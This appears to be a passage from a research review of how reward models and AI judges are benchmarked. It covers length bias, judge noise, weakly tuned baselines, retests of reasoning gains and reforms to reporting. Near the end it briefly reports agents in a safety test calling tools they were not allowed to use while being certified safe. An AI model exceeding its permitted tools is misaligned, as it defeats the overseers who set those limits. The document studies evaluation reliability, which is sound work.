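Adding more judges helps only with errors that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that shared errors can't be found from the judges' scores alone. Suppose each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the true quality were one point lower and every judge's error one point higher, all the scores would be exactly the same. If J judges have errors with the same variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

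s² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If nine judges each have error variance s² and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.56 s², which is no better than averaging about 1.8 independent judges. Finding the error that the judges share requires outside evidence, such as human votes or a program that tests the answer.

Skywork's training test may have a mild form of this problem, because GPT-4o and other commercial models helped label the preference data for its second series of reward models. If a related model judged the final chatbots, some of the second series' advantage over the first could come from preferences that the judge shares with the labeling models. The DPO result suggests that this effect is probably smaller than the six-to-nine-point advantage Skywork reported for its best reward model over the first series' 8B model.

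The University of New Hampshire paper *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes search systems in which the same kind of judge filters the training data or reorders the results, and then grades the system. A good grade may show only that the system has learned to imitate its judge.

### Length and formatting

A chatbot can also raise its win rate by writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues showed this in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2's baseline model. Asking it to be concise lowered its win rate against its own normal answers to 22.9 percent, and asking it to be verbose raised it to 64.3 percent.

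Their remedy is a length-controlled win rate. They fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ( a + b × tanh(d/s) + c × x ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here a is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of such differences, and x is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts only a little more than a large one. They then set d to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average P over all the instructions. By this measure, the concise and verbose versions of GPT-4 Turbo score 41.9 and 51.6 percent, so the range shrinks from 41 points to 10.

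Correcting for length can change which method scores higher. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained the same Llama model with DPO and with a rival method called ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scores 24.1 percent to DPO's 23.4 percent with length control, and 17.8 percent to DPO's 20.0 percent without it. Both gaps are within the noise, but a paper that reported only one score could present either method as better.

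Length control doesn't distinguish useful text from padding. If a new method produces longer answers because it adds steps that users need, the formula removes credit for those steps too. It also doesn't correct for headings and bullet points, although Arena-Hard offers a separate correction for style.

Newer judges may be less biased toward longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a bias of less than 0.011 across their 21 judges, using one set of instructions for comparing answers. Yang, Hou and Yang also found that stronger judges have less of this bias, though they still have some. Correcting for length is therefore most important for results from older judges, including the GPT-4 Turbo judge that AlpacaEval 2 normally uses.

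Zheng and colleagues showed in 2025, in work that Usami and colleagues cite, that an answer unrelated to the question can win on benchmarks scored by AI judges. This is a much worse failure than favoring length or formatting.

### What Arena-Hard's verdicts measure

Judges usually receive a list of criteria, but their verdicts may depend on something else. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this on Arena-Hard in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They asked four judges to rate each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. If the judges follow these criteria, the five ratings should predict the verdict.

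The ratings left 26 percent of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52 to 61 percent for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71 percent when the judge reasoned before answering and 87 to 91 percent when it didn't. Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations above 0.93.

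Feuer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can produce confident rankings that are largely noise, but their experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Ratings on different criteria should correlate, since a better chatbot is usually better at most things. Unexplained variation in single verdicts can also average out over 500 questions. When the verdicts were converted into Elo-style scores, as is usual for the benchmark, the five criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variation. Feuer and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversion hides uncertainty, but averaging would also improve the fit. The four judges were small or old even in 2025, and Arena-Hard's standard instructions don't ask for five separate ratings.

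The results show that readers can't tell from a higher Arena-Hard score which quality improved. A developer who reports a gain in correctness needs to measure correctness directly.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the instructions matter with a newer judge, GPT-4.1. For each of the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version, the judge compared a fixed answer by GPT-4.1 mini with one by o3-mini. Yorke varied the judge's instructions in eight ways and ran each variation at least twice.

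| Comparison with the standard instructions | Change in score (0–100) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions, run again | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Accuracy takes priority | −0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% |

Telling the judge to put accuracy first hardly changed the score. This fits Feuer and colleagues' finding that the written criteria have limited influence, although the two chatbots may be about equally matched on accuracy and on general helpfulness. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a larger effect, mostly because ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent of prompts. That version also dropped other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

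The overall score is much more stable than the individual verdicts because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two standard runs, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. A one-point change can still alter a model's rank when scores are close. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in three runs with identical settings.

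Developers who use a judge's verdicts as training labels don't benefit from this averaging. With the standard instructions, about one in five outcomes would change if they ran the judge again. Most of these changes involve close calls. When the first verdicts were evenly balanced, 43 percent of outcomes changed, compared with about 5 percent when the judge had a strong preference. Yorke therefore recommends repeating each setup and reporting how many individual outcomes change.

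### Poorly tuned baselines

A new method can also appear better because its developers spent weeks tuning it but ran the older method with default settings. Other fields of machine learning have known about this problem for years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues found that different implementations of the same algorithm performed very differently, so a researcher could make a baseline look weak just by choosing the wrong one. They also ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results looked like those of two different algorithms.

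Musgrave, Belongie and Lim reported a similar problem in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed large advances over two old loss functions, but many had given the new method a stronger network or tuned it on the test set. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and tuned them all on data separate from the test set, most performed about equally well.

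Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this kind of test on direct alignment algorithms, which train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO is the best known, and later papers introduced many variants and claimed improvements. For example, in 2024 Meng and colleagues reported that their method, SimPO, beat DPO by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard.

The retest covers DPO and seven other methods. Every method started from the same model, already trained on example answers, and used the same preference pairs. For each method, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried four learning rates and at least six values of β, a setting that controls how strongly training responds to the preferences. The table gives each method's best result. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the summaries, and the Arena-Hard scores are for an 8-billion-parameter one.

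| Method | Type of loss | Summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a reference | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (example answers only) | | 35.6% | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2 |
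| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5 |

Preference training produced a large gain with every method, but most of the claimed advantages over DPO disappeared. On summaries, seven of the eight methods scored within 2.4 points of each other, too close to tell apart with 500 examples. SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, just inside the combined margin of error.

The type of loss did make a difference. A typical pairwise loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen answer (c) and the rejected one (r):

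−ln σ( β(c − r) ).

A typical pointwise loss treats them separately:

−ln σ(βc) − ln σ(−βr).

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training wastes some of the model's capacity on moving both scores up or down together, which leaves less for learning difficult pairs.

On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into a top four and a bottom four. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, a model from another developer. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, pairwise methods matched or beat pointwise ones, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from the judge's preferences.

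Tuning mattered more than most of the published differences between methods. Adding and tuning a β setting, which ORPO and ASFT originally lacked, raised ORPO's win rate on summaries by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. A study that used the original ASFT as a baseline could have reported a large improvement from almost any other method in the table.

The retest doesn't prove that all pairwise methods are equal. With Mistral, SimPO beats IPO by 22.3 to 15.9 on Arena-Hard, well outside the margins of error, but IPO leads by 24.5 to 23.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with length control. Answer length or the different questions could explain the conflict. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings using the same benchmarks they report, which makes all the scores slightly too high, though every method had a similar number of attempts. The chat results still depend on GPT judges, and nobody seems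 to have published a retest in which people compare chatbots trained with these eight methods.

### Retests of reasoning gains

Papers on reasoning often test models on mathematics problems with known answers, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge's preferences. Unequal baselines can still create false gains. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran published models on six mathematics tests, using the same software and hardware throughout and tuning the sampling settings for each model. They ran the smaller tests ten times and the others three times.

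Many of the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The first two score columns below come from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, and the last is calculated from the published scores on all six tests.

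| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 49.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 48.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 51.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 53.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but almost nothing remained in the retest. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL both appear to have kept a gain of about 4.5 points over the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, and that FastCuRL's gains carried over poorly to the newer AIME 2025. This distinction is too sharp, because the two models have nearly the same average and DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2025 is 3.3 points, the value of one problem.

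Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models without this earlier training in reasoning. Oat-Zero, trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, raised the average from 32.7 to 43.4. It gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025, so its developers may have fitted their method to the older test. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general Qwen2.5 7B model, averaged 43.0, compared with 37.2 for Qwen's official chatbot version. It beat that version on five of the six tests, although Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it did so on all six.

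Supervised training on reasoning written by stronger models held up best. OpenThinker, which started from the same official Qwen chatbot, scores higher than that chatbot on every test and averages 51.6. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because OpenThinker was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, while the reinforcement-learning models were trained on their own attempts. The retest also covers mostly small models with public training recipes, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning at the largest AI companies.

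In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers to find the cause of such false gains. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developer or Hochlehnert and colleagues had found. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when measured correctly. Prabhu also worked on the earlier retest, so the two analyses aren't fully independent.

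One of the seven papers reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, and that correct rewards raised it by 28.8. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 64.3. Adding these gains to 64.3 would give 85.7 and 93.1, but the best version of the model in their retest, Qwen's own, scored only 82.9, so the paper reporting the gains almost certainly started from a lower baseline.

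Chandak and colleagues list ordinary reasons why a baseline may be too low, such as the wrong prompt format, a tight limit on answer length or software that fails to recognize a correct answer. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model to fit the test's format. The gain is real on that test, but a better prompt would have achieved much of it without training.

Random rewards can also have a real effect without teaching a model what is correct. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a choice between two options that were equally good on average. It drifted toward the option the starting model already favored, while a simpler algorithm didn't. If the approach a model already uses most in mathematics happens to work well, reinforcing it could raise the model's score without any useful feedback. This may explain why random rewards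 often failed with other model families in the paper that introduced them.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two further causes. Researchers may allow the trained model more computation than the baseline, or training may teach a model to guess when it would previously have declined to answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 50 right. If it starts guessing on the other 20 and gets five right, its accuracy rises from 50 to 55 percent, but its confident wrong answers also rise, from 30 to 45.

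Even a fair baseline can't show that a gain applies outside the benchmark. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions gives nearly the same score as training directly on its test questions. The two sets may be very similar, in which case a high test score is weak evidence of performance on different problems.

### Gains confirmed without an AI judge

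Human evaluation strongly supports the general benefit of RLHF. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on examples and then with RLHF, to those of the original model 85 percent of the time. When they gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers, a fairer baseline, people still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. Evaluators who hadn't helped produce the training data had similar preferences. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the gain is far larger than most of the disputed differences between newer methods.

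DPO's results were more mixed in the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, where only some of the chatbots they trained detectably improved on the original. So DPO can produce a gain that people notice, but whether it does depends on who or what labels the preference pairs.

Programming allows a stricter check because the answers can be run and tested. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write code, using a language model as the judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. They then ran the real tests on 90 problems not used in training. Before this training, the model scored 0.487 out of 1. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 0.871, close to the 0.900 from training with the real tests. A 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to only 0.704. Each judge's result comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the exact scores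 are uncertain, but both gains are many times larger than the variation of about 0.01 between seeds.

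## Which reporting reforms would help

Few researchers can check a gain as directly as Plesner and colleagues did by running their trained model's programs. For most claims, readers depend on what researchers report about their scores, and those reports often omit details readers need.

### What papers disclose now

Anand audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that use an AI judge to compare systems. Of the 320 papers sampled from a list of 628, 227 made such a comparison.

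| What the paper reports | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| The name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| The number of test questions | 70.0% |
| Any uncertainty, such as an error bar or a significance test | 45.8% |
| The judge's exact version | 38.8% |
| Whether the authors repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| Control of the order of the answers | 15.9% |

A language model coded the papers. For each item, it had to quote the passage containing the information or answer "not stated". A person then coded 30 papers without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed 88 percent of the time (kappa 0.73). They disagreed about whether judgments were repeated in only one paper. Judge versions were much harder to code. The person counted 73 percent of papers as giving the judge's version, while the model counted 53 percent. The figure for repetition is probably too high, because it includes papers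 that repeated a judgment only to swap the order of the answers.

About a third of the 227 papers leave out the judge's name or the number of questions. Readers need both to estimate the smallest difference that the test could detect. Missing details don't necessarily mean a result is weak, though. Anand compared 60 published gains with MT-Bench's floor. Of the 35 gains from papers that gave both details, 40 percent exceeded the floor, compared with 24 percent of the other 25, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

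Papers that introduce benchmarks seem to report uncertainty even less often. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers on new language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers intended. Experts coding the same paper agreed moderately (an average kappa of 0.52), so the exact percentages are uncertain, though coding errors could not plausibly account for the gap between 16 percent and a majority.

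*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 percent of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. This figure overstates the problem for trained reward models, which don't write answers and so have fewer settings to report. The original papers may also report some of the settings missing from the database.

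### Error bars and tiers

Error bars would help readers recognize gains that are too small for the test to detect. They take almost no extra work when the choice of questions is the only source of noise, because the developer already has the result for each question. With an AI judge, a useful error bar requires verdicts from several judges, but not necessarily more calls. Anand calculates that the best way to use 120 calls on MT-Bench is to have four judges score the same 30 questions. Given Anand's variance components, this design can detect a difference of about 0.39 points, compared with 0.52 points for one judge and 120 questions.

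Papers could also use a family of statistical models that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do, according to NIST, the US government's standards institute. NIST tested these statistical models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks.

Medicine's experience suggests that error bars alone won't change what authors claim. Medical journals began pressing authors to report confidence intervals in the 1980s. Fiona Fidler and colleagues found in 2004 that authors had largely complied but seldom discussed the intervals when they interpreted their results. A reward-model paper could likewise report error bars in an appendix and still claim "state of the art" in the abstract without discussing them. Stating the minimum detectable difference next to a model's lead over its competitors would make that harder.

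An error bar also covers only the sources of noise that its author included. It can't reveal leaked test questions or, as Afrin and Shihab proved, an error that all the judges share. A narrow interval around a biased score could make readers trust the score more than they should.

Tiers apply the same idea to a whole leaderboard. Xu and colleagues want leaderboards to group models whose order the test can't determine, as well as rank them. Anyone with item-level results can calculate the tiers in a few minutes. Tiers would make it harder to advertise a lead of a few tenths of a point as a new record, although nobody seems to have tested whether they change what developers claim.

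The number of models in the top tier depends on how cautious the maintainers want to be. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues find 13 models in the top tier with 80 percent rank intervals, 15 with 90 percent and 29 with 99 percent. Someone who must choose one model, at equal cost, should still pick the one with the highest score. Tiers are more useful when a smaller or cheaper model shares the top tier with the leader, because the buyer can save money without giving up a proven advantage. Making the test more precise is much more expensive, because halving the amount that luck is expected to add to the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

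### Scoring by the leaderboard's maintainers

If a benchmark's maintainers score every model with the same code, developers can't gain from a favorable average, template or tie rule. The benefit can be large for systems that write answers. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a language model that scored 63.7 on a knowledge test with one group's code and 48.8 with another's. In the paper's own tests on saved outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule moved scores by up to 20.9 points and made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places on a customer service test.

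Shared code could also standardize how failures are treated. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents, and none showed the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. Some counted a crash as a wrong answer, while many dropped crashed runs without a visible record. An AI judge that returns unreadable verdicts creates the same problem.

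Central scoring takes little time for trained reward models, since a small one can finish several benchmarks in under half an hour. It matters less for these models because they output a number that needs no interpretation, but even a one-point difference caused by software can decide first place. Independent scores are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of the model and benchmark pairs in their database had a result from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 51.9 percent of cases.

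The main risk of shared evaluation code is that one mistake affects everyone. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang and colleagues checked nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through shared software. In four, they confirmed that the software had leaked material it should have withheld, such as reference answers. Three of the leaks were still there at the time of the audit. Outsiders could find these leaks because the code was public, and one correction fixes the problem for every later entry. A mistake in a developer's private scoring code affects only that developer but is much harder to find.

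### Releasing the result for every item

If a paper releases its result for each item, other researchers can run paired tests, calculate tiers and look for impossible numbers. The files are small. A reward model's complete output on JudgeBench is 1,240 numbers, two for each pair of answers. For an AI judge, the release should include the written verdicts and the chatbot's answers, which take more space but still fit easily on a free hosting site.

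*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* shows that releasing item-level data is practical on a large scale, with an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. Researchers can also use the archive to find badly written items. Masters and colleagues found new results in old releases without running any models. In the saved records of one safety test, 20.6 percent of the responses the test had certified as safe came with a forbidden action, such as calling a tool the agent wasn't allowed to use.

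A promise to share data on request is a poor substitute for publishing it. Brown and Heathers, who developed the GRIM test, received fewer than half of the datasets they requested. Anand recommends better disclosure but offers the judgments behind the minimum detectable differences only on request, which makes these important numbers harder to check.

The best objection to publishing item-level results is that a developer who sees which items each submission got right can work out a test's hidden labels after a few submissions. Maintainers could avoid this by waiting to publish the results until they retire a set of questions. RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench don't have this problem, because their labels are already public.

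### Hidden tests, fresh tests and openness labels

Hiding test questions or replacing them regularly addresses contamination and adaptive overfitting. In August 2026 NIST launched a program that tests models on data their developers can't see (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The program starts with models that analyze images, so it won't help reward-model developers yet.

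Three labels for each of 2,000 new preference pairs would cost only $600 to $4,200 at Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label. Writing good prompts and checking the answers would probably cost more. Maintainers would also have to rescore older models on each new set, which is easy for open-weight models but impossible for models a company has withdrawn.

Testing models on new questions has revealed some inflated scores in grade-school mathematics. Results on the new questions in RewardBench 2 supported the claims made for Skywork's second series of reward models. Results from Kaggle competitions suggest that hidden labels and limits on submissions keep adaptive overfitting small.

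But keeping test sets secret also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels or ambiguous questions, and they have to trust the maintainers to treat all developers alike. Chatbot Arena's disputes over private testing show that this trust can weaken quickly. A reasonable compromise is to keep each set hidden for six months or a year, then publish it and start another. The top score will still include some luck, since hiding the questions doesn't remove sampling noise.

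Zhilin Wang proposed an easier step in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Leaderboards would label each entry as open-source, open-weight or closed, and only developers who also publish their data and training recipe would get the open-source label. This would weaken the market-for-lemons incentive to hide data, and maintainers would only need to add one column.

Evidence from journals on whether badges increase data sharing is mixed. Mallory Kidwell and colleagues reported in 2016 that after *Psychological Science* began printing badges on papers with public data, the share of its papers reporting such data rose from under 3 percent to 39 percent within about 18 months. The share changed little at similar journals without badges. In a later randomized trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, offering badges had no noticeable effect on data sharing. The journals differ in many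 ways, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a leaderboard.

A label also doesn't show whether a particular score is free of contamination. Skywork's first dataset was public, but its overlap with RewardBench went unnoticed until Lambert searched it, and most datasets won't get that attention.

### Stating the number of attempts

Papers should report how many models, checkpoints and settings the developer tried, so that readers can allow for luck in a top score. Papers should also give the number of training seeds and how much each baseline was tuned, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that tuning can matter more than the choice of method.

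Stating the number of training runs takes one sentence, and most training software already logs them. Repeating the training is much more expensive, especially when a method's scores vary widely between seeds. A developer who can't afford to repeat it for the largest model could repeat the main comparison on a small one.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed a fuller version of this in 2019. They asked researchers to report the best score they would expect after one attempt, two attempts and so on. They also showed that the number of attempts can change which of two methods scores higher, so a method that leads after 100 attempts may trail after five.

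Outsiders can't verify the number of attempts a developer reports, so a developer who admits to 50 will look worse than one who made 50 and reports three. The definition of an attempt is also unclear, since a researcher may abandon a run after an hour or reuse a setting from an earlier project. The number would be most reliable on a hidden test, where the maintainers can count submissions themselves.

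### Choosing the main result in advance

In medicine, trial registration requires researchers to state publicly, before they have results, which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 percent).

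None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, while all the later ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Other things changed around the same time as registration, so other explanations for the drop in positive results are hard to rule out. Tougher comparisons probably don't explain it, since Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods (60 and 64 percent). Company involvement was common in the later trials, but that should have produced more positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved by then, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had taken a larger part in running the trials. Kaplan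 and Irvin write that they can't call the link with registration causal.

Registered reports go further than registration. The journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as they follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* counts more than 300 journals that offer this format, which began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013.

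*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced bias a plausible reason for much of the gap. The gap may also exist because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, such as findings that others have failed to replicate.

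Studies that also include ordinary preregistration, where authors file a plan but get no promise of publication, show smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two such studies. In one, 64 percent of results were positive with preregistration and 79 percent without it, and in the other the figures were 48 and 66 percent. The promise of publication may therefore matter at least as much as the plan, because it removes the reason to hide a failure.

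Registered reports don't seem to be duller than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty.

In machine learning, a developer can run a benchmark in minutes, see the result and then register a plan. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because hospitals and ethics boards know about a drug trial long before it ends. Waiting months for reviewers to approve a plan would also be a serious drawback, because models go out of date so quickly. Registered reports suit retests better than announcements of new models. For example, a study of whether SimPO really beats DPO would be valuable whichever method won, and researchers could write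 the plan before training anything.

A plan for the analysis can restrain authors who want to follow it, even if nobody enforces it. Yang and colleagues chose their main measure before testing whether GPT-4.1 was better at locating bugs from SWE-bench than similar bugs from outside it. The difference was 10 points, but its 95 percent interval ran from −3 to 23, so they called the result inconclusive. Three of their secondary measures gave intervals that excluded zero, and without the plan they could have presented any of those as the main result.

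### Checklists and official standards

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist since 2019. It covers topics such as training details, error bars and computing resources, and takes perhaps an hour to complete. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34 percent of reviewers in the first year found the answers useful for evaluating a paper. The share of accepted papers with public code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019, but NeurIPS introduced a policy encouraging code submission at the same time, so the increase can't all be attributed to the checklist.

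Conferences on language processing adopted a similar checklist. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) compares authors' answers to it with a count from 50 papers published in 2018, before the checklist. Reporting seems to have improved at first and then stalled, but the comparison is weak because the later figures are self-reported. Among reviewers at two conferences in 2021, 17.0 percent called the checklist very useful, 59.9 percent somewhat useful and 23.2 percent not useful.

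Checklists can remind honest authors of things they forgot. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that they can't confirm what anyone did, because an author who invented the results could complete one just as easily. In 2024 NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that compared checklist answers with the paper, but this kind of check can only show whether the paper mentions error bars, not whether they are right.

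Authors also tend to leave forms unused when they have to enter the same information several times. Reuel and colleagues therefore fill in their evaluation cards automatically from existing databases. One of these is Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of test results launched in February 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a result on the model's page, with a link to the full record. Filling in cards automatically is a promising way to reduce authors' work, but the 96.5 percent figure shows that a database can't supply details that nobody recorded.

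Government bodies have also begun to write guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft on how to test language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. No final version seems to have appeared. In August NIST published another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own tests.

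NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a guide to automated evaluations in July. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, which is where many state-of-the-art claims go wrong. Conferences and leaderboards are better placed to improve these claims because they can reject papers or entries that lack the necessary details.

### A place to publish refutations

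Several of the most useful criticisms in this field first appeared outside journals and conferences, including Lambert's note on the RewardBench overlap and Wang's blog post about JudgeBench. Skywork corrected its dataset after Lambert's note but doesn't seem to have answered Wang's post, and no venue required it to.

In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. The nearest precedent is the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility challenge, in which participants tried to reproduce papers from the conference. The journal *ReScience* published a selection of their reports. It seems no one has measured whether the challenge made later papers more reliable.

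A refutations track would need reviewers with the time and equipment to check a critic's experiments. Critics also make mistakes, as the errors in Wang's table and in the criticism of Chatbot Arena show. AI tools can now find several errors in almost any paper, so the track would soon fill with trivial corrections unless it had strict standards for acceptance. It could require critics to show that an error changes a paper's conclusion, and publish the original authors' reply with each criticism.

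### A reporting list for reward models and AI judges

The list below starts with the reforms that help readers most for the least work. Releasing item-level results comes first because others can use them to calculate much of what a paper leaves out.

1. Publish the score or verdict for every test item, along with the answers if a judge graded them.
2. Give the exact model and test versions, the scoring code and the averaging rule. For a judge, add the run date, the full instructions, the order of the answers and the treatment of ties and unreadable verdicts.
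3. Report the lead over the closest rival with a paired 95 percent interval and the minimum detectable difference. If an AI judge did the scoring, use at least two judges from different developers.
4. Say how many models, checkpoints and settings were scored on the test, and how much tuning the baselines received.
5. State whether the weights, data and code are public, how the data were checked for test questions, and how many matches remain.
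6. If the paper credits a method, repeat the main comparison with several seeds and change only that method.
7. If the paper claims better chatbots, train some with the new reward model and with its closest rivals, then have people or a program check the results.

Skywork's second paper offers a claim to practice on. It says that the main 8-billion-parameter model beats every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks. For RewardBench 2, a version that follows the list could read:

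> Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, using the official average over six domains. The best earlier open-weight reward model in our comparison scores 76.7. The lead is 7.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4.3 to 10.5 that reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions. The smallest detectable lead is about 3.1 points. The benchmark's developers list the same score for our model. We scored K models on this test before release and trained this one with R different seeds. The weights and the score for every answer are public, but the training data are not. We removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt. These results do not show how much of the lead comes from our data curation. When we used the model to train chatbots, AI judges rated them higher than chatbots trained with our earlier reward models, but we did not test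 other developers' reward models this way.

Skywork would have to supply K, R and the file of scores. The interval is for an unpaired comparison, and readers could use the file to calculate a more precise, paired one. The whole passage is too long for an abstract, but the two scores and the interval would fit, since they take about as many words as "achieves state-of-the-art performance across seven major benchmarks".
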